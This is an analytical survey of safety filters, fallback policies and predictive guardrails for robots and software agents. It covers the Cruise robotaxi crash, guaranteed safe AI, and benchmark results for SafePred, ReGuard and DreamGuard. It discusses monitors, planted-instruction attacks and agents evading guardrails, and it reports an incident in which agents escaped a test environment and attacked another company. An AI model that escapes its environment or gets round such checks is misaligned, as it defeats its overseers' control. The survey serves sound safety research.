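Suppose a cart needs three steps to brake and is in a recoverable state. If the filter rejects the next action, the cart takes its first braking step. The other two steps are still free of failure, and the cart stays stopped after them, so the state after the first step is recoverable too. The filter accepts an action only if it leads to a recoverable state. Either way, the cart is in a recoverable state one step later, and the same reasoning applies to every step after that.

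The argument requires a known safe end state, a tested route to it, and enough time to complete that route. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) expresses this time as a backup horizon. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 2.5 seconds to stop. If its filter predicts only 2 seconds ahead, the prediction ends before the car stops, so the filter treats the car as unrecoverable even on an empty road. *Physical AI* adds that the horizon must cover delays in sensing and switching, and that the designer needs rules for returning control to the task controller afterwards.

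Such filters can also be too cautious, because they check whether the backup would work, not whether the robot's own plan is safe. Suppose a delivery robot needs four seconds to cross an empty road. A filter using model predictive shielding checks whether the robot could take one more step and then stop. That would leave it standing in the road, so the filter blocks the crossing. Another method, gatekeeper, finds the longest time the robot can follow its own plan before switching to the backup. The robot can cross and stop on the far pavement, so gatekeeper allows the crossing, but this relies on a four-second prediction of the traffic.

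A learned filter will sometimes accept a hazardous proposal. Mootz and colleagues prove that, if the calibration is valid and the backup works, a hazardous proposal takes the system out of the recoverable set with probability at most δ. If δ is 2% and one proposal in 100 is hazardous, this could happen as often as once every 5,000 steps on average. After that, the backup is no longer guaranteed to recover the system.

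Designers also have to choose which fallback to use. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compares holding still, retreating and two ways of searching for a safe correction. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) arranges its fallbacks in a sequence in which the robot brakes, then reverses to its last state with a permitted action, then replans, and finally asks a person to take over. It also recommends that designers report how often the robot uses each fallback, because a robot that is safe only by constantly stopping is not useful.

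### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless taxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and an accompanying technical analysis by the consultancy Exponent.

A human driver in the next lane hit the pedestrian first, knocking her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact, with her underneath. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact. A twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi moved off again to pull over and reached 7.7 mph. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already moving. It stopped early because its software detected a slipping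 wheel, and might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The software never detected the pedestrian under the car, although a side camera showed her legs throughout.

The pull-over was a safety feature meant to bring the taxi to what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman says this term means only a stable stopped state, not the lowest possible risk. A taxi parked at the kerb is usually a good end state, but driving there was safe only if nobody was under the car. With a person under it, the taxi began its backup manoeuvre from outside the recoverable set, and it chose that manoeuvre because it had misjudged the crash.

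Staying still would have required the taxi to know much less about its surroundings. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) proposes a fallback that uses only the measurements that remain reliable after a monitor detects a problem. One of its safe end states is an aircraft stopped on the ground, where it needs to take no further action. Koopman likewise recommends waiting briefly for remote assistance after a collision. But staying still would be wrong on a railway crossing, and Cruise had already faced heavy criticism for stranded taxis that blocked traffic.

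Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's conclusion that the taxi could not have predicted the accident. But Koopman concludes from the same analysis that almost two seconds before the other car hit the pedestrian, the taxi's predicted paths for the two were consistent with a collision, and its software didn't account for that possibility. He also concludes that the taxi could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane.

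The investigators were not independent of the company. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors, and Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. There is still little reason to doubt the details of the dragging, because they are damaging to Cruise.

Cruise staff did not point out the dragging in their first meetings with regulators, though the company said the evidence did not establish that they had intended to mislead anyone. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles, its chief executive resigned, and it cut 24% of its workforce. Koopman argues that failing to disclose the dragging did more than the crash to shut down the company's operations.

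### Declaring where a system may operate

Developers of automated cars also declare an operating domain, which lists the conditions in which the car may drive, such as road types, speeds and weather. The car has to monitor these conditions and stop, or hand over to a person, when they no longer hold. This would have helped the car with weaker brakes in the earlier example. If its domain excludes wet roads and it detects the rain early enough, nobody needs to know its stopping distance on them.

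The Cruise taxi was on a city street in a 25 mph zone, and its top speed before the crash was 19.1 mph. California had allowed Cruise to operate without a safety driver, and Koopman found no mention of environmental conditions as a cause. A list of road and weather conditions wouldn't have excluded the event that created the danger.

A self-driving car also needs a backup that works slightly outside the conditions it was designed for, because it can't stop the moment conditions change. For example, a car that isn't designed for fog still has to drive through some of it to pull over.

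Developers cannot list every situation an agent will meet in an open-ended environment, but they can specify which files it may change, whom it may write to and how much it may spend. *Physical AI* suggests a separate mechanism to keep a general-purpose controller within a narrower, validated scope. The survey also proposes a "validity lease" for each planned sequence of actions, after which the robot must check the sequence again. Similarly, an agent's permission to change a database could expire after an hour. The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked another company, is evidence that declaring a boundary is not enough to keep agents within it.

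### A half-finished database migration

Suppose an agent is moving a shop's customer accounts to a new database. If it stops when the website already uses the new database but a third of the accounts are still in the old one, those customers can't log in, so stopping immediately is unsafe. The agent can instead move the accounts in batches, keep the website working after each batch, and finish or cancel the current batch before it stops, like the robot that crosses the road before stopping.

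An undo log records the old value before every change, so a program can restore the values in reverse order. This works as long as nobody else has changed the same data. Suppose the agent corrects a customer's balance from £100 to £120, and the customer then spends £30, leaving £90. Restoring the logged value would set the balance to £100 and erase the purchase. The right reversal is to subtract £20, leaving £70, but somebody has to design one for each kind of change. Such a reversal also can't cancel a confirmation email that the website has already sent.

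The old database is the main safeguard, so a person should approve its deletion. Until then, a full rehearsal on a copy can show whether the rollback works and how long it takes. If the rollback takes five hours and the shop opens in three, the migration can no longer be reversed in time, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

Other programs can check much of the work, for example by comparing the number of accounts and the total of all balances. These checks would miss an agent that swapped every customer's billing and delivery addresses.

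Blocking further changes also doesn't repair earlier ones. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports 14 cases in which a program in use had failed and both proposed replacements also failed their tests. Keeping the failed program never restored safety, while returning to an earlier, valid version restored it in all 14 cases.

### A negotiation by email

If an agent negotiating with a supplier stops responding, the supplier may sell to someone else, or accept the agent's last offer and expect the company to honour it. The closest thing to a safe end state is a holding message that promises a reply from a person, combined with a rule that nothing is binding until someone signs. This doesn't help if the supplier's offer expires before anyone is available.

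The agent also can't undo a disclosure. If it tells a supplier that the company would pay up to £50,000, the supplier will still know the figure even if a second email asks them to disregard it, and a log would only record the mistake.

The safeguards therefore have to act before the agent sends anything. With staged permissions, the agent might begin by writing drafts for a person to check, then send routine questions by itself, and later make offers within a price range. A mail server can enforce a list of recipients, but it can't reliably recognise a commitment, because a sentence such as "we'll make sure you don't lose money on this" might count as a promise to pay.

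Results from one stage are also limited evidence about the next. If 200 independent drafts contain no serious error, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1.5%, but only for drafts written under the same conditions. Suppliers may behave differently once they learn that no person reads the messages. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with automated cars, whose test results may stop applying if human drivers become more aggressive around them.

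It would also be hard to tell when the agent had left its domain. Suppose the company allows it to discuss only prices, and the supplier asks it to "confirm the usual terms". The request sounds routine, but agreeing to it could change who pays for defective parts. The supplier is probably best placed to notice this and may benefit from not mentioning it.

### A power plant

Power plants have established shutdown procedures, but a shutdown takes more than a single action. A nuclear reactor still produces about 6% of its full-power heat just after the chain reaction stops, so cooling has to continue. A gas plant is easier to stop, but a shutdown that is safe for the plant can create a hazard for the grid, which loses the plant's output. If the plant supplies 1,000 of a region's 20,000 megawatts, other sources must quickly replace 5% of the supply, or some customers may lose power.

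Operators can reopen a valve, but they can't reverse a blackout or the damage to an overheated pipe. But many of the hazards are measurable, as in the chemical plant discussed earlier, so a separate protection system can shut the plant down at fixed limits whatever the agent does, as long as the instruments work.

The agent can also hand control to a human operator, but this takes time. Suppose the cooling water will run out in 12 minutes. If the operator needs 10 minutes to understand the situation and 5 to start another pump, the pump will start 3 minutes after the water runs out. An operator who rarely runs the plant by hand may need longer. Cruise's remote staff connected within seconds, but too late to prevent the dragging. A backup policy that relies on a handover therefore also needs a way to keep the system safe until the operator can act.

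### Verifying plans before they run

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more ambitious approach called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a world model that describes the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier must prove that a plan meets the specification according to the world model, or prove an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. For the power plant, the specification might require the chance of overheating to be below one in a million.

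They argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence in a critical system, and compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each approach would provide if it succeeded. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, and the world models in latent safety filters would belong there too. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the whole model, and level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. A single system can combine levels, for example by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker model of the people around it.

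In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that a proof covers a simplified model, not the world itself. His example is the Perseverance lander, where the guarantee covered the onboard software but not the physical landing on Mars. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

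A forum post, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, answers that a model can be correct without being exact, for example by predicting only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. But such a model has the same weakness as the earlier list of braking hypotheses that left out the wet road. If the real temperature can exceed 50 degrees, the verifier will still approve a plan that relies on the limit, because nothing in the model shows that the limit is wrong.

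Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can include the model's own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that passes verification should meet its specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

As in LeCun's calculation for language models, this probability falls as n grows. For ε = 0.1%, it is only 37% after 1,000 steps. Someone also has to justify the value of ε with evidence from outside the proof.

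Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible if an AI can be dangerous by carrying out complicated plans reliably. This argument is less convincing, because an agent's model only has to be accurate enough for the plan it carries out, while a verifier's model has to cover everything that could go wrong. Some harms, such as a mistaken deletion, require no reliable planning. Even if an accurate model exists, people may not be able to audit it. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and proving the plan safe for all of them. In the email negotiation, if that set included a supplier who misreads messages or exploits every ambiguity, this requirement might rule out almost every useful message.

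Their reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions is stronger, because experts can inspect written assumptions. That is a good reason to write an explicit model, though it doesn't show that the assumptions are true.

The forum post also recommends checking for differences between the model's predictions and what happens, and switching to a more conservative policy when they appear. In one version, the verifier only has to prove that, over a short period, a simpler controller could still recover the system. This makes verification much easier, but the system's safety then depends on the simpler controller, which would again need a safe end state, a working route to it and enough time to get there.

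A general agent would need a new world model for each unfamiliar task, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could help write them. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on this task in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. Each language model wrote three formal models of each of nine simple games, 135 in total. Of these, 134 passed a mechanical audit, which checked, for example, that the formal model ran and that its probabilities were consistent. Only 28 of the 134 exactly matched the researchers' own version over the first three moves.

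The other 106 were not necessarily wrong, since a model can lose points for dividing one state into two. The researchers also switched off the language models' reasoning and counted only first attempts. But a verifier could produce a correct proof from a model that leaves out an important action, and the mechanical audit would not reveal the omission. On more open-ended situations, only 104 of 135 generated models passed the audit, and no human reviewers had yet judged whether the models represented the situations accurately.

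### The programme in 2026

ARIA, a British government research agency, has changed the direction of the largest test of these ideas. *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (ARIA, 2024) describes the original plan to build an AI "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in applications such as balancing electricity grids. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says the agency cancelled a funding round for specialised AI because he expected general-purpose models to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway.

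Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out its revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The programme moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme, due to end in 2027, still aims to certify control systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, but its initial focus is cybersecurity.

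Verification has a better record there. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The database migration is the closest of the three tasks to this. A verifier could prove that every account will appear exactly once in the new database, because that can be stated precisely. But it would also need a specification of which address is for billing and which is for delivery.

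## Predictive guardrails tested on software agents

A verifier needs a formal model of the task, and most software tasks don't have one. Researchers have therefore tested language model agents with guardrails that rely on learned predictions, as robot safety filters do. The results so far are mixed, and the tests leave out several of the conditions under which robot filters failed.

### SafePred

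*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Its motivating example is an agent that upgrades the system's copy of Python to get a project running. The project then runs, but system services that need the old version break, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system. A guardrail that checks only the current screen would probably allow the upgrade.

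SafePred's world model is a general-purpose language model with a long prompt. The guardrail works as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, a language model extracts rules from safety documents, merges duplicates and stores each rule as structured text with an identifier, a scope, a description and a risk level. A general rule says that every action must serve the user's task.
2. When the agent proposes an action, the world model receives the rules, the task, the agent's plan, a text version of the screen and up to seven recent steps.
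3. It describes what will change on the screen, which is the short-term prediction. For the long-term prediction, it describes whether the action helps or blocks the rest of the task and whether the effects are reversible.
4. It lists the rules that the action would break, and a fixed formula turns this list into a risk score.
5. If the score is above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation and a suggested alternative, revises its plan and proposes another action.

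The fixed formula takes a learned prediction as input, as a guardrail cost would. But the long-term prediction is a single judgement in words, not a simulated sequence of states. Chen and colleagues chose this design because they consider multi-step simulation unreliable, and because an attacker can plant instructions on any later screen.

SafePred was tested on two benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. The 100 tasks used from OS-Harm take place in ordinary desktop programs and cover both planted instructions and the agent's own misbehaviour. WASP has 84 web tasks in which an attacker has planted instructions on the page. The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent followed the rules and the share it completed.

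| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed rules | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: followed rules | WASP: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95% | 16% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Rules shown to the agent | 92% | 17% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

HarmonyGuard also checks the agent's output against written rules and returns corrections, but it doesn't predict consequences. SafePred did better on every measure. On OS-Harm, SafePred used 1.9 times as many tokens as the unguarded agent and took about three times as long, roughly the same time as HarmonyGuard.

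These scores are weaker evidence of foresight than they seem. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks, and the unguarded agent already followed the rules in 41 of them. SafePred raised this to 44. The general safety prompt did too, but with it the agent completed only one task. The paper reports SafePred's completion rate on these tasks as 35%, which is its rate for all 100 tasks. Subtracting the 24 short-term tasks from the 35 completed overall leaves 11 of 44, or 25%, compared with 10 of 44 without a guardrail.

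The clearest gains were in resisting planted instructions, where the danger is already visible on the screen. Chen and colleagues had several guardrails label single actions from WASP as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. Some of the improvement in completed tasks may also come from a second language model advising GPT-4o on its plan.

SafePred also had an unusual advantage, because the researchers took the safety rules for each benchmark from the paper that introduced it, so the rules already covered the kinds of harm in the test. They report that SafePred does worse when a rule is vague, even if it predicts the future state correctly. A smaller version, SafePred-8B, was trained on larger models' predictions from OS-Harm and then followed the rules in 94% of tasks on the same benchmark, so the 94% figure doesn't show how it would do on other benchmarks.

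### Recovery instead of refusal

SafePred can only request another proposal from the agent. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained guardrail called ReGuard that supplies a replacement action. ReGuard starts from the same safety value as robot filters, but its state is a text description that a small language model encodes.

ReGuard learns from outcomes in a simulator, so nobody has to label text as safe or dangerous. For a driving task, the margin l is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The model learns a value Q for each action in each situation:

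Q = (1 − γ) × l + γ × min{l, highest Q at the next step}

where l is the margin after the action and γ is a number just below 1, which makes the training settle. With γ = 0.99, suppose an action leaves the car 3 m from an obstacle, but the best available next action has a value of −1. Then Q is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.96, so the guardrail rejects the action although the car is still clear of the obstacle. In its place, it chooses the action with the highest Q. (The version used for driving also includes the distance to the goal.)

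The simulated car moves at a constant speed past two fixed obstacles, and the agent can steer left, steer right or go straight. Driving by itself, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, succeeded in 40%. A controller with access to the car's exact state succeeded in 85% and failed in 13%, so some of ReGuard's failures may have been unavoidable.

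ReGuard was less reliable at recognising when recovery was impossible, flagging only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery policy would fail. Pandya and colleagues conclude that it overestimates the policy's ability to recover. Overestimating is the more dangerous error because it makes the filter intervene too late.

They then used ReGuard to protect three other language models and compared it with LlamaGuard, a safety classifier that can only refuse. They had retrained LlamaGuard on 200,000 driving examples, labelled by whether the next step ended in a crash. ReGuard gave the highest success rate with all three models. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because each refusal ended the simulation before the crash. It completed no more runs than the unprotected agents. Adding a separately trained recovery policy to LlamaGuard made little difference, because it detected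 the danger too late for the agent to recover.

This is good evidence that a monitor and its backup policy need to fit each other, but weaker evidence against refusal in general. The car had no brakes, whereas an agent that refuses to send an email usually leaves the situation unchanged.

In a shopping task, ReGuard had to remove up to five items from a cart to bring the total under $50. It succeeded with seven of eight carts, the same as GPT-4o, while the small model it was built from succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to say much about how the three compare.

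In the last test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver played by another language model. Failures fell from 55% to 25% of runs with an ordinary driver, and from 68% to 57% with one who ignored any advice that didn't sound urgent. ReGuard intervened at 62% and 72% of steps, respectively. Its prompt contained the correct steering choice, so the test measured its ability to persuade the driver rather than to find the safe action.

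### Judging the present scene

*EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler guardrail for household robots, one that doesn't use a world model to predict later states. The guardrail takes one image and a proposed action, and outputs whether the combination is risky and why. For example, watering a plant above a power strip is risky, but moving the power strip away is not.

The guardrail was trained on about 15,000 pairs of synthetic images and actions. The larger of its two versions judged risk correctly in 71% of new synthetic examples, but in only 54% of examples with real photographs. People scored 86% on a sample of the examples with photographs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best general model tested on the photographs, scored 58% and called 83% of the harmless cases risky.

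Other models chose a suitable precaution 90% of the time when given an explanation that identified the right hazard and type of risk, compared with 28% when both were wrong. The guardrail can't warn about a hazard outside the image, such as a lit stove behind the robot.

### A latent filter for software

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is much closer to a latent safety filter. Its world model resembles the Dreamer models used in robotics, but it learns from records of software agents using tools. DreamGuard compresses the history into a latent state, predicts the state after the proposed action, and computes one score for immediate danger and another for risk that builds up over several steps. For instance, an agent might find an internal file, move it to another folder and later create a public link, a leak that can be recognized only from the whole sequence.

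Lin and colleagues set the thresholds as in UNISafe, by conformal calibration on safe runs, which limits false alarms. They trained and calibrated the guardrail on one benchmark, then used the same thresholds on three others.

| | SafetyDrift (used for training) | AgentDojo | ASB | ASSE-Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs flagged | 96% | 77% | 74% | 77% |
| Safe runs flagged | 4% | 29% | 14% | 10% |

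False alarms rose to about three to eight times their original rate, as expected when the new runs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration runs. Part of the decline may instead be because SafetyDrift focuses on slow build-up, while the others focus mostly on immediate attacks. Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating with data from each new setting.

DreamGuard's developers also ran SafePred on these benchmarks, where it flagged between 15% and 38% of unsafe runs. They had a reason to prefer their own system, and their test counted alarms without measuring whether SafePred's advice helped an agent. Still, SafePred's results fell far short of those its designers reported. DreamGuard took about 0.025 seconds per check, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred.

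### How well language models predict harm

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model to predict what a computer will do. In one example, the model initially expected Postfix, a mail server program, to look up a delivery route before checking whether the recipient existed. After training, it correctly predicted the opposite order and changed the right setting. A wrong prediction of this kind shows up in the next response, but a guardrail also has to predict harms that appear later.

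Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They had seven language models predict which actions in recorded runs would break a safety rule, up to six actions ahead in office-style software tasks and three ahead in household simulations. Several models caught far fewer of the risky actions beyond the first predicted step, but their overall accuracy stayed fairly steady because most actions were safe.

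The researchers also tested four agents with predictions they could choose to consult, and with predictions that could block an action. Optional predictions lowered the safety score of two agents on the software tasks. Blocking raised the score for all four by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but lowered task completion for three. On the household tasks, blocking increased the share of tasks completed safely for only one agent. Blocking used 6.3 times as many tokens as running without predictions on the software tasks, and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks.

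Zhao and colleagues then changed what the guardrail told one agent, Qwen3.5-27B, on the software tasks.

| Feedback to the agent | Safety score | Task completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Inverting the guardrail's predictions produced the highest safety score, probably because the agent did so little that it broke few rules. A higher safety score alone therefore doesn't show that a guardrail's predictions are good. Future tests should include a control with inverted predictions.

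The last row is more important for the comparison with robots. A sandbox here is a copy of the environment where the guardrail can run the action and see the real result. Using one removes most of the error in predicting the next step, yet the safety score was about the same as with the language model's prediction. Most of the remaining violations must therefore have other causes, such as effects that appear later or decisions the agent makes afterwards.

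In *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), a guardrail that judged single actions well also did little to make whole tasks safer. The best guardrail tested classified 80% of 324 actions correctly. When it protected an agent through whole tasks, the share of tasks completed unsafely fell only from 37.8% to 33.3%, and the share completed safely didn't change.

### What researchers have tested

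The table asks the same four questions about the four guardrails and the blocking guardrail that Zhao and colleagues tested.

| Guardrail | Tested on unfamiliar situations? | Agent optimised against it? | Reported its own uncertainty? | Had a safe fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePred | By a rival group, with poor results | No | No | No, it asks for another action |
| ReGuard | New agents, but the same obstacles | No | No | Partly, a learned recovery policy that sometimes fails |
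| EMBGuard | Yes, real photographs after synthetic training | No | No | No, the agent chooses what to do |
| DreamGuard | Yes, three new benchmarks | No | No, only calibrated risk scores | No, it stops the action |
| Guardrail tested by Zhao and colleagues | Partly, with rules drawn from other tasks | No | No | No, it asks for another action |

The results in the first column are consistent with the robot evidence. EMBGuard and DreamGuard both did worse on unfamiliar material, as the robot filter did with stiffer bags of sweets.

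Nobody in these studies trained an agent to get past its guardrail or had a planner search thousands of actions for one that would pass. SafePred checked one proposal at a time, the mildest case in the earlier arithmetic on search, so its good results don't show how it would perform as a cost inside a planner. SafePred also gives the agent its reason for rejecting an action, which could help the agent find a safer action or a harmful one that the world model misjudges. Researchers could test which happens by rewarding an agent for completing tasks while a frozen guardrail blocks some of its actions, and using a separate simulator to count the harms.

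The uncertainty column has a different gap. Robot studies have compared ensemble disagreement with the real error and found cases where disagreement stayed low as the error grew. The software studies show that predictions of harm become less accurate further into the future, but they don't show whether any measure of confidence falls too. Unless it does, an agent that uses confidence to decide which actions to check with a person will ask about the wrong ones.

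The evidence on fallbacks comes almost entirely from a simulated car, a robotics problem described in text. SafePred's procedure doesn't specify what the agent should do once it has used up its permitted attempts. This omission may be harmless when the agent is drafting an email, but not when it is halfway through a database migration. None of the benchmark scores separates tasks an agent can safely abandon from those it can't.
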